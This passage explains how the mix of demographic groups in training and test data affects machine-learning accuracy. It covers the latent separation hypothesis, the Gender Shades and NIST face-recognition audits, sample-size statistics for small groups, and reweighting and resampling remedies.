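Alloula and colleagues looked for a general rule about when a group's share matters. Besides the coloured digits described earlier, they used chest X-rays, skin images and online comments that a model had to classify as toxic or not. They divided each dataset in several ways, for example by sex, age or X-ray angle, and for each division they varied the groups' shares of the retraining data as they had for the digits.

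They then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy. Its slope is the change in accuracy as the group's share goes from 0 to 100 per cent. The table gives some of the average slopes, in percentage points, for retraining only the model's last layer and for retraining the whole model.

| Data | Division | Last layer | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images | Source of the image | 2.0 | 12.9 |
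| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Skin images | Sex | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Chest X-rays | Angle (front or side) | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Skin images | Random halves | −0.1 | −1.0 |

The paper reports slopes from 0 to 0.14, or 14 percentage points, but the upper figure fits only the results for retraining the whole model. The random halves should have a slope of zero, so a slope of about 1 point in the skin images may be due to chance. Sex hardly mattered in the chest X-rays but mattered much more in the skin images, so the same division can matter for one task and not for another.

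The researchers tested three usual explanations for why some groups benefit more than others:

- The group was scarce in the data that the model first learned from.
- The model was inaccurate for the group to begin with.
- One outcome was much more common than the other within the group.

None of these explanations predicted the benefit consistently. A group's original share of the data was not significantly correlated with the benefit in any of the three datasets. For example, X-ray patients with medical devices such as tubes made up less than a quarter of the original data, but increasing their share did not reduce the model's error on them. The model's initial accuracy was significantly correlated with the benefit in the X-rays and the comments, and the balance of outcomes was significantly correlated with it in the comments.

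Their alternative, the latent separation hypothesis, is that a group's share of the retraining data matters more when the numbers that encode the group's inputs inside the model differ from those for other groups. If the encodings of women's and men's X-rays are alike, what the model learns from men's X-rays will also work for women's.

The researchers measured the difference with the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose one number in the encoding is low for 50 per cent of healthy women, medium for 30 per cent and high for 20 per cent, while the figures for healthy men are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, and the distance is half their sum, which is 10 points, or 0.1. Comparing people with the same diagnosis prevents a difference in disease rates from being mistaken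 for a difference in encoding.

The researchers also prove a theorem about two models that use the same fixed encoding but whose last layers learned from different mixes of groups. If the distance between the groups is at most *ε* for each of two possible labels, then for any group *a*

|Acc₁(*a*) − Acc₂(*a*)| ≤ 2*ε* + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

Here Acc₁(*a*) and Acc₂(*a*) are the two models' accuracies on the group, and Acc₁ and Acc₂ are their overall accuracies, with both labels counting equally. If *ε* is 0.05 and the models are 80 and 81 per cent accurate overall, their accuracies on women can differ by at most 11 percentage points.

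The proof relies on the last layer receiving only the encoding. If sick women and sick men have nearly the same encodings, a model must detect the disease about equally often in both. The same applies to healthy people, so each model's accuracy on women is within *ε* of its overall accuracy. The two models' accuracies on women can therefore differ by at most 2*ε* plus the difference in their overall accuracies.

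The theorem shows that a small separation limits the effect of changing the mix, but not that a large separation makes the mix matter. The limit is also loose. In the skin images, even random groups had a measured distance above 0.25, partly because the test set was small, so the theorem allowed differences of more than 50 points. The researchers also measured the distance for each number in the encoding separately and averaged the results. Two groups can look alike on every number and still differ in how the numbers combine, so a small measured distance does not strictly meet the theorem's condition.

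The main support for the hypothesis is therefore experimental. Separation was correlated with the effect of a group's share in all three real datasets. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers retrained whole models or trained them from scratch. They also trained an X-ray model to encode groups more similarly. This cut the average effect of a group's share from 1 percentage point to zero, which suggests that separation is a cause of the effect and not just a sign of it. But overall accuracy fell from 79.4 to 73.7 per cent, so this training would be a poor remedy.

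The most practical test used CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two large models each already trained on over a million images. Both models' encodings separated X-rays strongly by the angle they were taken from, but much less by the patient's age, ethnicity or sex. As the hypothesis predicts, balancing the data by angle improved the average accuracy for the groups, while balancing it by sex or race did little.

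The paper's main text puts the gain from balancing by imaging groups at about 3 percentage points in both models, but the caption of the accompanying chart gives 2. The appendix reports slightly over 3 points for RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, and about 3 for CheXagent when the researchers adjusted some of its inner layers as well as its last one. The 2-point figure is probably for CheXagent with only its last layer retrained, so 2 to 3 points is a fair summary.

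Developers could use the measure to decide which groups to collect more data from before they retrain a model, but they could not use it to find the best share for each group. Most of the effects were modest, perhaps because nearly all the models had already been trained on data from every group before retraining. The broad categories could also hide differences between smaller groups. The researchers warn that others could misuse their results to avoid paying for data about marginalised groups.

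### When data from a new source does harm

New records often come from a different hospital, website or country, and they can make results worse for the people a model already serves. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a hospital wants to estimate the average of some measurement for its patients, and that individual measurements have a variance of 1. With 20 records, the average squared error of its estimate is 1/20, or 0.05. It could add 80 records from a second hospital, where the true average is higher by *b*. The combined estimate would have an error of

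1/100 + (0.8*b*)²

The first part is smaller than before because there are more records. The second part arises because four-fifths of the records come from patients with a different average. If *b* is 0.1, the total is 0.016, so the new records help. If *b* is 0.5, the total is 0.17, so they do harm.

The benefit also depends on how much data the first hospital already has. Adding the second hospital's data helped when the first had 20 records. But if the first has 400 records and adds 1,600 from the second, with *b* still 0.1, its error rises from 0.0025 to 0.0069.

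The exception to Rolf and colleagues' formula mentioned earlier comes from the ISIC skin images. The largest study, called SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them harmless lesions. Leaving SONIC out raised the model's ranking score from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies, where guessing scores 0.5. Part of the reason may be that including SONIC lowered the share of malignant lesions in the training data from about 18 to about 10 per cent. Many SONIC images also contain coloured dots, so a model can recognise those images as harmless without learning anything about skin.

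Alloula and colleagues cite a similar finding by Shen and colleagues in *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), that a model meant for one setting can work better with part of the available data than with all of it. New sources can still help. In the ISIC experiment, leaving a study out usually made results worse on images from that study.

### Which findings conflict

Some of these results concern different questions. The failures that Schrouff and colleagues report arise when a group is linked to an outcome, and they accept that balancing groups can correct ordinary under-representation. Larrazabal and colleagues compared each sex's results under different mixes of women and men in the data, while Weng and colleagues also compared the sexes with each other. More women in the data can improve results for women without making them equal to men's. The two studies do differ on how consistent the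 improvement is, since Weng and colleagues found a strong effect only for some diseases. The two teams selected patients and images differently, which may explain the difference.

The steep changes that Rolf and colleagues found are also compatible with the flat lines that Alloula and colleagues found. The formula allows for groups whose own records are no more useful to them than other groups' records, and most of Alloula and colleagues' models had already been trained on data from every group.

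Researchers disagree about whether the worst-served group should get more of the data. Claucich and colleagues found that this worked in both of their real datasets. Alloula and colleagues found that a group's initial accuracy did not reliably predict how much it would benefit, and in the NIH X-rays even training only on women left them with worse results for pneumothorax. Giving the worst-served group more of the data is therefore reasonable to try, but not a general rule.

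The results from Čevora and colleagues conflict with the formula, which implies that replacing men's records with women's in a dataset of fixed size can never make results worse for women. In one collection, doing so made women's results worse for left kidneys. The SONIC images are another exception to the formula. Both effects were small, and the kidney result needs repeating. Developers can check whether extra records help a group by retraining the model and measuring that group's error again, if the test data contain enough of its members.

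## How skewed or small test sets hide unequal performance

Test data can hide a model's poor results for a group in three ways. The overall score can conceal a small group's errors, the group can have too few test cases for a reliable score, or the test data can leave out the same people as the training data.

Many developers compare their models by testing them on the same public datasets, called benchmarks. Suresh and Guttag call it evaluation bias when a benchmark does not represent the people a model will be used on. This can do more damage than a fault in one company's data, because developers across a field tend to keep the designs that score best on a popular benchmark. If the benchmark contains few people from a group, serving that group better raises a model's score only slightly.

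### How an average conceals a gap

Suppose that a model is right about 95 per cent of the people in group A, who make up 95 per cent of the population, and 70 per cent of those in group B, who make up the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 70 = 93.75 per cent

The overall accuracy is close to A's figure and does not show B's. Even a model wrong about every member of B would score 90.25 per cent. A gain of 1 percentage point for A raises the overall score as much as a gain of 19 points for B, so a company that judges its models by overall accuracy has little reason to work on B.

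Suresh and Guttag note that people like single figures because they make it easy to say which of two models is better. Reporting each group's accuracy separately would expose the gap in this example, but a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still make different kinds of error. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men take a medical test, and 100 of each are ill. A model misses 50 ill women and wrongly flags 20 healthy ones. It misses 10 ill men and wrongly flags 60 healthy ones. It is 93 per cent accurate for both sexes, but its false negative rate is 50 per cent for women and 10 per cent for men.

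Different people may also care about different errors, as lenders and loan applicants do, so Suresh and Guttag recommend that specialists and the people affected help choose the groups and measures.

### Gender Shades

The best-known example of averages hiding a gap in performance is software that classifies faces as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested such products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017.

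"Gender Shades" first examined two face-image benchmarks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released one, IJB-A, as a geographically diverse collection, but only 4.4 per cent of its 500 people were dark-skinned women, while 59.4 per cent were light-skinned men. In the other, Adience, 7.4 per cent were dark-skinned women.

The researchers therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin colours and their high proportions of women in parliament. They classified people by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and skin colour can vary widely within a race. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. The researchers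 then grouped the three lighter types together and the three darker types together, and split both groups by gender. Each of the four resulting groups made up 21 to 30 per cent of the test set.

| Product | Dark-skinned women | Dark-skinned men | Light-skinned women | Light-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
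| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The table gives error rates, which the paper defines as the share of a product's answers that were wrong. However, the numbers match the share of each group's faces that the product misclassified. Weighting the four rates by group size gives each product's overall error rate.

Results by sex alone or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7 per cent for women and 12.9 per cent for dark-skinned people, but 20.8 per cent for dark-skinned women. They made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for more than 60 per cent of each product's errors.

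The same products would have looked much better on a test set with IJB-A's mix of people. If each group's error rate stayed the same, IBM's overall error would fall from 12.1 to 5.1 per cent and Microsoft's from 6.3 to 2.2 per cent. Actual error rates on IJB-A would probably be higher, since its photographs vary more in pose and lighting.

Poor photographs could have caused some of the errors, because the African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by analysing the South African portraits separately. These were consistent and sharp, and showed both light-skinned and dark-skinned members of parliament. The error rates for dark-skinned women there were similar, at 23.8 per cent for Microsoft, 36.0 for Face++ and 33.1 for IBM.

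The audit could not show that a shortage of training examples caused the errors, because none of the companies said what data it had used. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour alone might not explain the errors. The products may also have been trained on too few examples of certain facial shapes, or of certain ways women and men present themselves.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows the error for dark-skinned women.

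| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

Overall error also fell at Microsoft, Face++ and IBM, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the gains for dark-skinned women did not reduce overall accuracy. The audit probably prompted some of this work, since IBM and Microsoft mentioned it when they announced their new versions. But nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so the comparison cannot show how much the other three would have improved without the publicity.

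IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for dark-skinned women, about a fifth of the auditors' figure. But it counted only the faces that its software classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. Leaving out difficult cases can therefore hide a gap even when a company reports results for each group separately.

### Face recognition today

Unlike software that classifies sex, face recognition software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. It reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A false match is a match between photographs of two different people, and a miss is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

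NIST reported in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms performed differently for different demographic groups, and it still tests new algorithms as companies submit them. According to its *FRTE Demographics* page, with results last updated in March 2025, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match overall. It then measures the false match rate separately for 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. It compares people within the same group, which is a harder test than comparing, say, a young man with an old woman.

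*Face Recognition*, a June NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), reports one algorithm's false match rates for men aged 20 to 35. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for men from Eastern Europe and 1 in 1,550 for men from West Africa, or about 15 times as high.

When software searches for a face in a large database, it has many chances to find a false match. In another of Grother's examples, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match about once in 16 searches for East Asian women and once in 1,300 for East European men. Even a test set designed to be balanced can leave out a group that later turns out to matter, as *Gender Shades* did by including no country in Asia.

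These are single examples, and algorithms differ widely. The examples also do not mean that face recognition is inaccurate in general. Grother describes recent algorithms as extremely reliable at finding a person in a database from a good, fairly recent photograph, with demographic differences among the remaining caveats.

According to NIST, misses depend heavily on the photograph. For example, the lighting may be too dim for dark skin, or the camera may be at the wrong height for a very tall person. Better cameras would help with misses but would do little about false matches, which NIST says occur mainly because faces resemble each other. The rate of false matches can differ between groups even in excellent photographs, and NIST lists under-representation in the training data as one possible cause.

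Performance gaps between demographic groups may be shrinking in a related task, estimating a person's age from a photograph. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the newest algorithms in NIST's May 2026 tests had smaller demographic disparities and lower average errors.

NIST's tests are independent, but NIST keeps the photographs private, so developers cannot use them to look for problems themselves. In 2025, Sony AI released a public alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It contains 10,318 images of more than 1,900 people, all of whom consented, according to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*. It is meant for many tasks that involve pictures of people, not only face recognition. Developers can use it to compare results across cameras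 and surroundings as well as across groups of people (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*).

FHIBE's creators compared it with 27 existing datasets. According to Nature Asia, it contains more self-reported information and a notable proportion of people from groups that such datasets often neglect. Self-reporting avoids one weakness of *Gender Shades*, whose researchers had to judge people's sex from names, titles and appearance. It also avoids a weakness of NIST's tests, which use country of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity.

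The creators found FHIBE difficult and expensive to make, which helps explain its modest size. Even if its 1,900 people were spread evenly across two sexes, six skin types and five age ranges, each of the 60 combinations would contain only about 32.

### When a group has few test cases

A score from a small number of test cases depends partly on which cases happened to be included. If a model's true accuracy for a group is *p* and the test contains *n* of its members, chosen at random, the measured accuracy will usually fall within this distance of *p*:

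1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This is the 95 per cent margin of error. The square root is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the result. A random test set of 1,000 people would contain about 50 from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population. If *p* is 90 per cent, the margin is about 8 percentage points for those 50 people and 2 points for the other 950. The developers would therefore know the model's accuracy quite precisely for the majority but only roughly for the minority.

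*Gender Shades* found gaps too large to be due to chance. Its test set included about 270 dark-skinned women, so IBM's error rate of 34.7 per cent for that group had a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. With only the 22 dark-skinned women in IJB-A, the margin would have been about 20 points.

Detecting a smaller gap takes many more cases. Suppose that a model is 90 per cent accurate for one group and 85 per cent for another. Researchers usually want a test with 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size. They also want no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when no gap exists. The number of cases they need from each group is about

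(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.90 and *p*₂ = 0.85, this is 7.84 × 0.2175/0.0025, or about 680 cases from each group. With 50 cases from each group, the chance of detecting the gap would be only about 12 per cent, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the model performs equally well for both.

Extra cases from the majority help only up to a point. Even with unlimited majority cases, the developers would need about 400 from the smaller group. Getting 680 people from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population would take a random sample of about 13,600.

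Measuring false negative rates requires an even larger test set, because only people who have the condition count. If 10 per cent of the smaller group are ill, finding 680 ill members takes 6,800 members of the group, or a random sample of about 136,000 people. The diabetes study described earlier had fewer than 340 cases across all its groups.

Small test groups can also make a model look unequal when it is not. If a model has a true accuracy of 90 per cent for each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test cases, the best group will score about 97 per cent on average and the worst about 81.5 per cent, a gap of almost 16 points. The worst group's score will look like a serious problem. If developers then collect more data from that group and test it again, its score will probably rise even if the new data did nothing, because the first score was unusually low by chance.

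*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises the common practice of calling a model unfair if the gap between groups exceeds a fixed limit, regardless of the groups' size. With a limit of 10 points, auditors would often raise false alarms about groups of 50. They would also ignore a gap of 5 points between groups of 5,000, although chance would almost never produce one that large.

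### Getting reliable figures for small groups

The most direct remedy is a stratified test set, in which developers decide in advance how many people to include from each group. They might test 700 people from A and 700 from B, even though B makes up only 5 per cent of the population. The rule of thumb of 30 records per group, mentioned earlier as a threshold for coverage, is far too low here because it leaves a margin of error of about 11 percentage points at 90 per cent accuracy.

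The plain average over a stratified test set with equal numbers from each group does not describe a population in which the groups differ in size. If a model is 95 per cent accurate for a group that makes up 95 per cent of the population and 70 per cent accurate for the remaining 5 per cent, the plain average is 82.5 per cent, but accuracy across the population is 93.75 per cent. To recover the population figure, developers must weight each group's accuracy by its share of the population. They need to know those shares and each person's group, and the people they test from each group must be typical of it.

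NIST uses a large test of this kind to study how ageing affects face recognition. Grother describes 3.8 million searches, balanced by sex, age and the time between photographs. The software generally recognised men more easily than women, but not when the first photograph dated from the person's teens. When the first photograph showed a young teenager and the second was taken ten years later, an algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5 per cent of females and 22.3 per cent of males. Comparing the sexes across all ages combined would have hidden this reversal.

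When developers cannot obtain more cases, they can at least report an interval instead of a single number. The simple formula for the margin of error works badly for small groups with high scores. For a group with 50 correct answers out of 50, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the model can never make a mistake. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, works better for such groups. For 45 correct answers out of 50, it runs from 78.6 to 95.7 per cent. As a quick rule, if a test of *n* cases produces no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/*n*. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on the light-skinned women in South Africa's parliament, but there were only about 27 of them, so its true error rate for such women could have been as high as 11 per cent.

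These intervals assume that the test cases are independent. FHIBE has more than five images per person on average, and a model that fails on one picture of somebody will often fail on another. If its errors on two pictures of the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the 10,318 images would give about as much information as 3,200 images of different people. The intervals therefore need to account for the number of people as well as the number of pictures. They also measure only the effect of chance, so a biased sample can give a narrow interval around the wrong answer, as Meng showed in work on large datasets.

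Comparing many groups requires a stricter standard for each comparison. If developers test 20 groups that have no real gaps in performance, and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 per cent. Dividing the accepted risk for each group by 20 reduces that chance to 5 per cent or less. But detecting a fall from 90 to 85 per cent would then take about 1,300 cases per group instead of 680.

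Ferrara proposes a method that uses a different test depending on the size of the group. For large groups, it uses a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error and checks whether the result is too large to be chance. That calculation is unreliable for small groups, so for these the method uses Bayesian inference, which combines the test results with an explicit starting assumption about which accuracies are plausible. Ferrara also identifies a "no-power zone", in which a group is too small for any conclusion. If a model is 90 per cent accurate for one group of 50, the formula above implies that its accuracy for another group of 50 would have to fall to about 68 per cent for a test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap.

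Statisticians can also improve an estimate for a small group by borrowing strength from the others. One method moves each group's measured accuracy towards the overall average:

estimate = *w* × group's accuracy + (1 − *w*) × overall accuracy

The weight on a group's own result is *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²), where *τ* measures how much true accuracy varies between groups and *s* is the standard error of the group's result. A small group has a large standard error, so its estimate moves further toward the overall accuracy. Suppose overall accuracy is 90 per cent and *τ* is 3 percentage points. For a group with 50 test cases, *w* is about a third, so a measured accuracy of 80 per cent becomes an estimate of 86.7 per cent. For a group with 950 cases, *w* is about 0.9, and the same result becomes 81 per cent.

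This would remove most of the false gaps among the 20 identical groups, because statisticians would find little real variation between groups and set *τ* close to zero. The estimates are also closer to the truth on average. But the method assumes there is no reason in advance to expect any group to do better or worse than the rest. If the model is 70 per cent accurate for one group of 50, the estimate would typically be around 83 per cent, which could hide the problem the audit was meant to find.

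Another version estimates the effect of each attribute separately and adds the effects together, so that results for dark-skinned men and light-skinned women help predict the result for dark-skinned women. *Gender Shades* shows how badly this can fail. With Face++, light-skinned women had an error rate 5.2 points higher than light-skinned men, and dark-skinned men had one 0.1 points lower. Adding these differences to the 0.8 per cent error for light-skinned men predicts an error of 5.9 per cent for dark-skinned women, but the actual error was 34.5 per cent. Borrowing strength is therefore useful for ranking many small groups or deciding where to collect more test data, but it is poor evidence that a model works well for a particular group.

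### People missing from both training and test data

Developers usually split one collection of records into training and test sets, so anyone missing from the collection is missing from both. If a hospital's records include no uninsured patients, neither set will include any, however carefully the developers split the records.

Suppose a model scores 95 per cent on its test data, but a tenth of the people it will serve belong to groups missing from those data. Its accuracy for those groups could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. If the test data represent everyone else well, its overall accuracy in use could therefore be anywhere from 85.5 to 95.5 per cent. Testing it on a hundred times as many records from the same source would not narrow either range.

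Selective labels can cause this kind of failure, as with the ECG models described earlier. Wrong labels can have a similar effect. If doctors' diagnoses are treated as correct, a model that misses the same patients as the doctors will score well.

Face detection software can also keep people out of a benchmark, because collectors of large face datasets often use it to find suitable pictures on the web. Buolamwini and Gebru cite MegaFace, whose creators used a detector to choose a million images from a collection of Flickr photographs. If the detector tends to overlook dark-skinned people in poor light, few such pictures will reach the benchmark, and a recognition system could score well without being able to handle them. The creators of IJB-A avoided using a detector for this reason, although their benchmark still contained few dark-skinned women.

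The remedy is to test the model on data from another source. Suresh and Guttag suggest adding cases where an existing test set has few or, if that is not enough, building a new benchmark. This works only if the new source does not have the same gaps. For example, a second hospital may also see few uninsured patients. FHIBE includes only people who agreed to take part, and *Gender Shades* used only official portraits, so good results on those portraits would not show that software works on blurred security footage.

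A new benchmark can also become less informative as developers keep using it to choose between models, since they may pick ones that suit its particular pictures. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ did not have the *Gender Shades* images when they updated their products, but the paper gave enough information to assemble the same portraits. A test on different people would have been stronger evidence that the products had improved in general.

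Outsiders can check for missing groups only if developers say who is in their data. In 2017, none of the three companies in *Gender Shades* described its training data or gave results on existing benchmarks in its product documents. Buolamwini and Gebru mention a similar problem in medicine. Esteva and colleagues had shown that software could detect skin cancer in images as accurately as experts, but nobody could measure its accuracy for different skin types without images labelled by skin type. Gröger and colleagues found in their study of public skin images that such labels remain rare.

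Buolamwini and Gebru called on developers to publish the demographic makeup of both training data and benchmarks, along with results for each group. Developers would also need to give the number of people in each group, because percentages alone do not show how precise each result is.

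## What reweighting, resampling and new data collection can correct

When a model performs poorly for a group, developers can reweight or resample their existing records, generate artificial records or collect more real ones. Each remedy depends on an assumption that the training data alone may not confirm.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | How much each record counts | A group's records resemble its members in the use population | Very small groups; networks that fit every training record |
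| Resampling | How often each record appears | The same | Copies add no information, and discarding records loses some |
| Worst-group training | The aim of training | Developers know each person's group | Very small groups; networks that fit every training record |
| Synthetic records | Adds artificial records | The generator knows what the missing records would look like | Features that its source material lacks |
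| Targeted collection | Adds real records | The labels are accurate and people agree to take part | Groups whose outcomes the features cannot predict |

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting makes the group shares in training match those of a chosen population, usually the use population. It weights each record from group *g* by the group's share of that population, *γ_g*, divided by the group's allocation, *α_g*.

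Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of 1,000 training records but 30 per cent of the people the model will be used on. Each of the group's 100 records gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each of the other 900 gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The 100 records then count as 300 and the 900 as 700, so training minimises the average error for the mix of people the model will be used on.

The cost is a loss of precision. One unusual record from the smaller group now has the influence of three, so the model depends more on who happened to be in the sample. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size:

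(Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*² = 1,000²/(100 × 3² + 900 × 0.78²) ≈ 690

If errors vary equally in both groups, the weighted data give an average error about as precise as 690 equally weighted records would. Larger weights reduce precision far more. If the group made up 1 per cent of the records and half of the use population, each of its records would have a weight of 50, and the 1,000 records would give an average only about as precise as 40 equally weighted records would.

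Weighting by group can correct a subpopulation shift, but not selection that depends on the outcome. No weighting can represent a group that has no records.

Some reweighting methods aim to reduce a model's unfairness directly. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each training record affects the model's errors on each group, then reduces the weight of records that seem to make the model less fair. With one version, measures of unfairness fell by more than half in 19 of 28 tests. The weighted data need not match any real population, so the method does not correct representation itself.

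### How much weight to use

With limited data, full importance weighting usually goes too far. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, derive a better weight. Let *λ* be the smaller group's total share of the weight in training. Setting *λ* to the group's training share, *s*, means no correction, and setting it to the target share, *t*, means full correction. For certain models, they prove that the extra error on the use population, compared with the best possible model of that type, is on average at most

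*a*(*λ* − *t*)² + *v*(*λ*²/*n*₁ + (1 − *λ*)²/*n*₀)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of records from the smaller and larger groups. The first part is the bias from training for the wrong mix of people, and its constant *a* is larger when the groups need more different rules. The second part is the variance from relying on a limited number of records. Completing the square shows where the variance is lowest:

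*λ*²/*n*₁ + (1 − *λ*)²/*n*₀ = (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀)(*λ* − *s*)² + 1/*n*

The variance is therefore lowest at the training share, while the bias is lowest at the target share. If *b* stands for *v*(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀), the limit on the error is *a*(*λ* − *t*)² + *b*(*λ* − *s*)² plus a constant. Its slope is zero when

*λ* = (*a* × *t* + *b* × *s*)/(*a* + *b*)

This is an average of the two shares, so the best weight lies between them, a compromise that statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose *a* is 0.1, *v* is 1 and the shares are again 10 and 30 per cent. With 1,000 records, *b* is 1/100 + 1/900 = 0.011 and the best *λ* is 0.28. With 100 records, *b* is 0.11 and the best *λ* is 0.19. The table gives the limit on the extra error for each choice.

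| Weighting | 100 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| None (*λ* = 0.10) | 0.0140 | 0.0050 |
| Full (*λ* = 0.30) | 0.0144 | 0.0014 |
| Best (*λ* = 0.19 or 0.28) | 0.0121 | 0.0014 |

With 100 records, ten of them from the smaller group, full weighting is slightly worse than no weighting. With 1,000 records, it is almost as good as the best weighting. If both groups need the same rule, *a* is zero and no weighting is best.

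Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, had already derived a formula of this kind for linear regression. In their example, the groups have different baselines but the model can use only one. With nine features in the model, a noise variance of 1 and baselines that differ by 1, their formula also gives 0.28 and 0.19.

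In practice, developers do not know *a* and *v*. Asiaee and Aryan suggest trying several values of *λ* between the two shares and keeping the one with the lowest weighted error on records held back from training. This choice is unreliable when the smaller group has only a handful of records. Their proof covers simple models such as regularised logistic regression, but not neural networks in general.

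### Apparent gains from fairness constraints

A fairness constraint is a condition that developers impose on a model during training. Demographic parity, for example, requires the model to give a favourable prediction to the same proportion of each group. Researchers usually judge a constraint by comparing the constrained model with an ordinary one. If the training data contain too few women, the ordinary model is fitted to the wrong mix of people. A constraint that happens to give women's records more influence may raise accuracy, although correcting the group shares would do so more directly. Asiaee and Aryan argue that some reported gains from fairness constraints arise in this way, and that wrong group shares can also distort estimates of how much constraints reduce accuracy.

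Their clearest evidence comes from one experiment with the Adult census data. They trained models on 1,000 records, 5 per cent of them from women, to do well on a population that was half women. The ordinary model was 74.8 per cent accurate, the model constrained to satisfy demographic parity 76.2 per cent and the model with shrinkage weights 77.5 per cent. The parity constraint seemed to add 1.4 percentage points to the ordinary model's accuracy, but the constrained model was 1.3 points less accurate than the one with shrinkage weights.

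This is weak evidence for a general claim. The paper gives no margin of error for these three figures, and they are hard to reconcile with another of its tests on Adult. In that test, ordinary training reached 82.3 per cent with the same number of records and an even smaller share of women (1 per cent).

In the main tests, the constraint lowered accuracy with or without correction. When women made up 30 per cent of the Adult training data, it lowered accuracy by 4.1 points before correction and 4.5 after. When Black defendants made up 30 per cent of the COMPAS training data, correction raised the measured loss from 3.8 to 4.5 points. These results suggest that wrong group shares can make the loss from a constraint look smaller than it is. They do not show that wrong shares can make the loss look larger, or how many published comparisons have this fault. Asiaee and Aryan also say that a constraint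 may be worth the lost accuracy when equal treatment is the goal.

Shrinkage itself improved accuracy only slightly. With 10 per cent of records from the under-represented group, it raised accuracy from 82.8 to 83.1 per cent on Adult and from 65.2 to 66.8 per cent on COMPAS. When a group is very small, avoiding full weighting matters more than finding the ideal weight. With 500 Adult records, only five of them from women, accuracy was 82.3 per cent with shrinkage, 82.1 with ordinary training and 81.3 with full weighting.

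### Copying and discarding records

Over-sampling repeats records from the smaller group, and under-sampling discards records from the larger one. To raise a group with 100 of 1,000 records to 30 per cent, developers could either use each of its records nearly four times on average or keep only 233 of the other 900, leaving 333 records in total.

Developers resampling a dataset can choose at random which records to copy or discard. Shahbazi and colleagues also describe "preferential sampling", which starts with borderline cases, the ones hardest for a model to assign to either class.

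Discarding data can work better than weighting in a large neural network. Such a network can often classify every training record correctly, and an error close to zero stays close to zero when multiplied by a weight of three. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton found that weights had a large effect early in training. After enough training, most of the weights they tried, with ratios of up to 256 to 1, made no visible difference. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a mathematical account of this.

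Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect of reweighting with L2 regularisation, which penalises a network for having large internal weights. But the size of the correction then depends on how strong the penalty is as well as on the group shares, and they knew of no obvious way to choose the penalty's strength.

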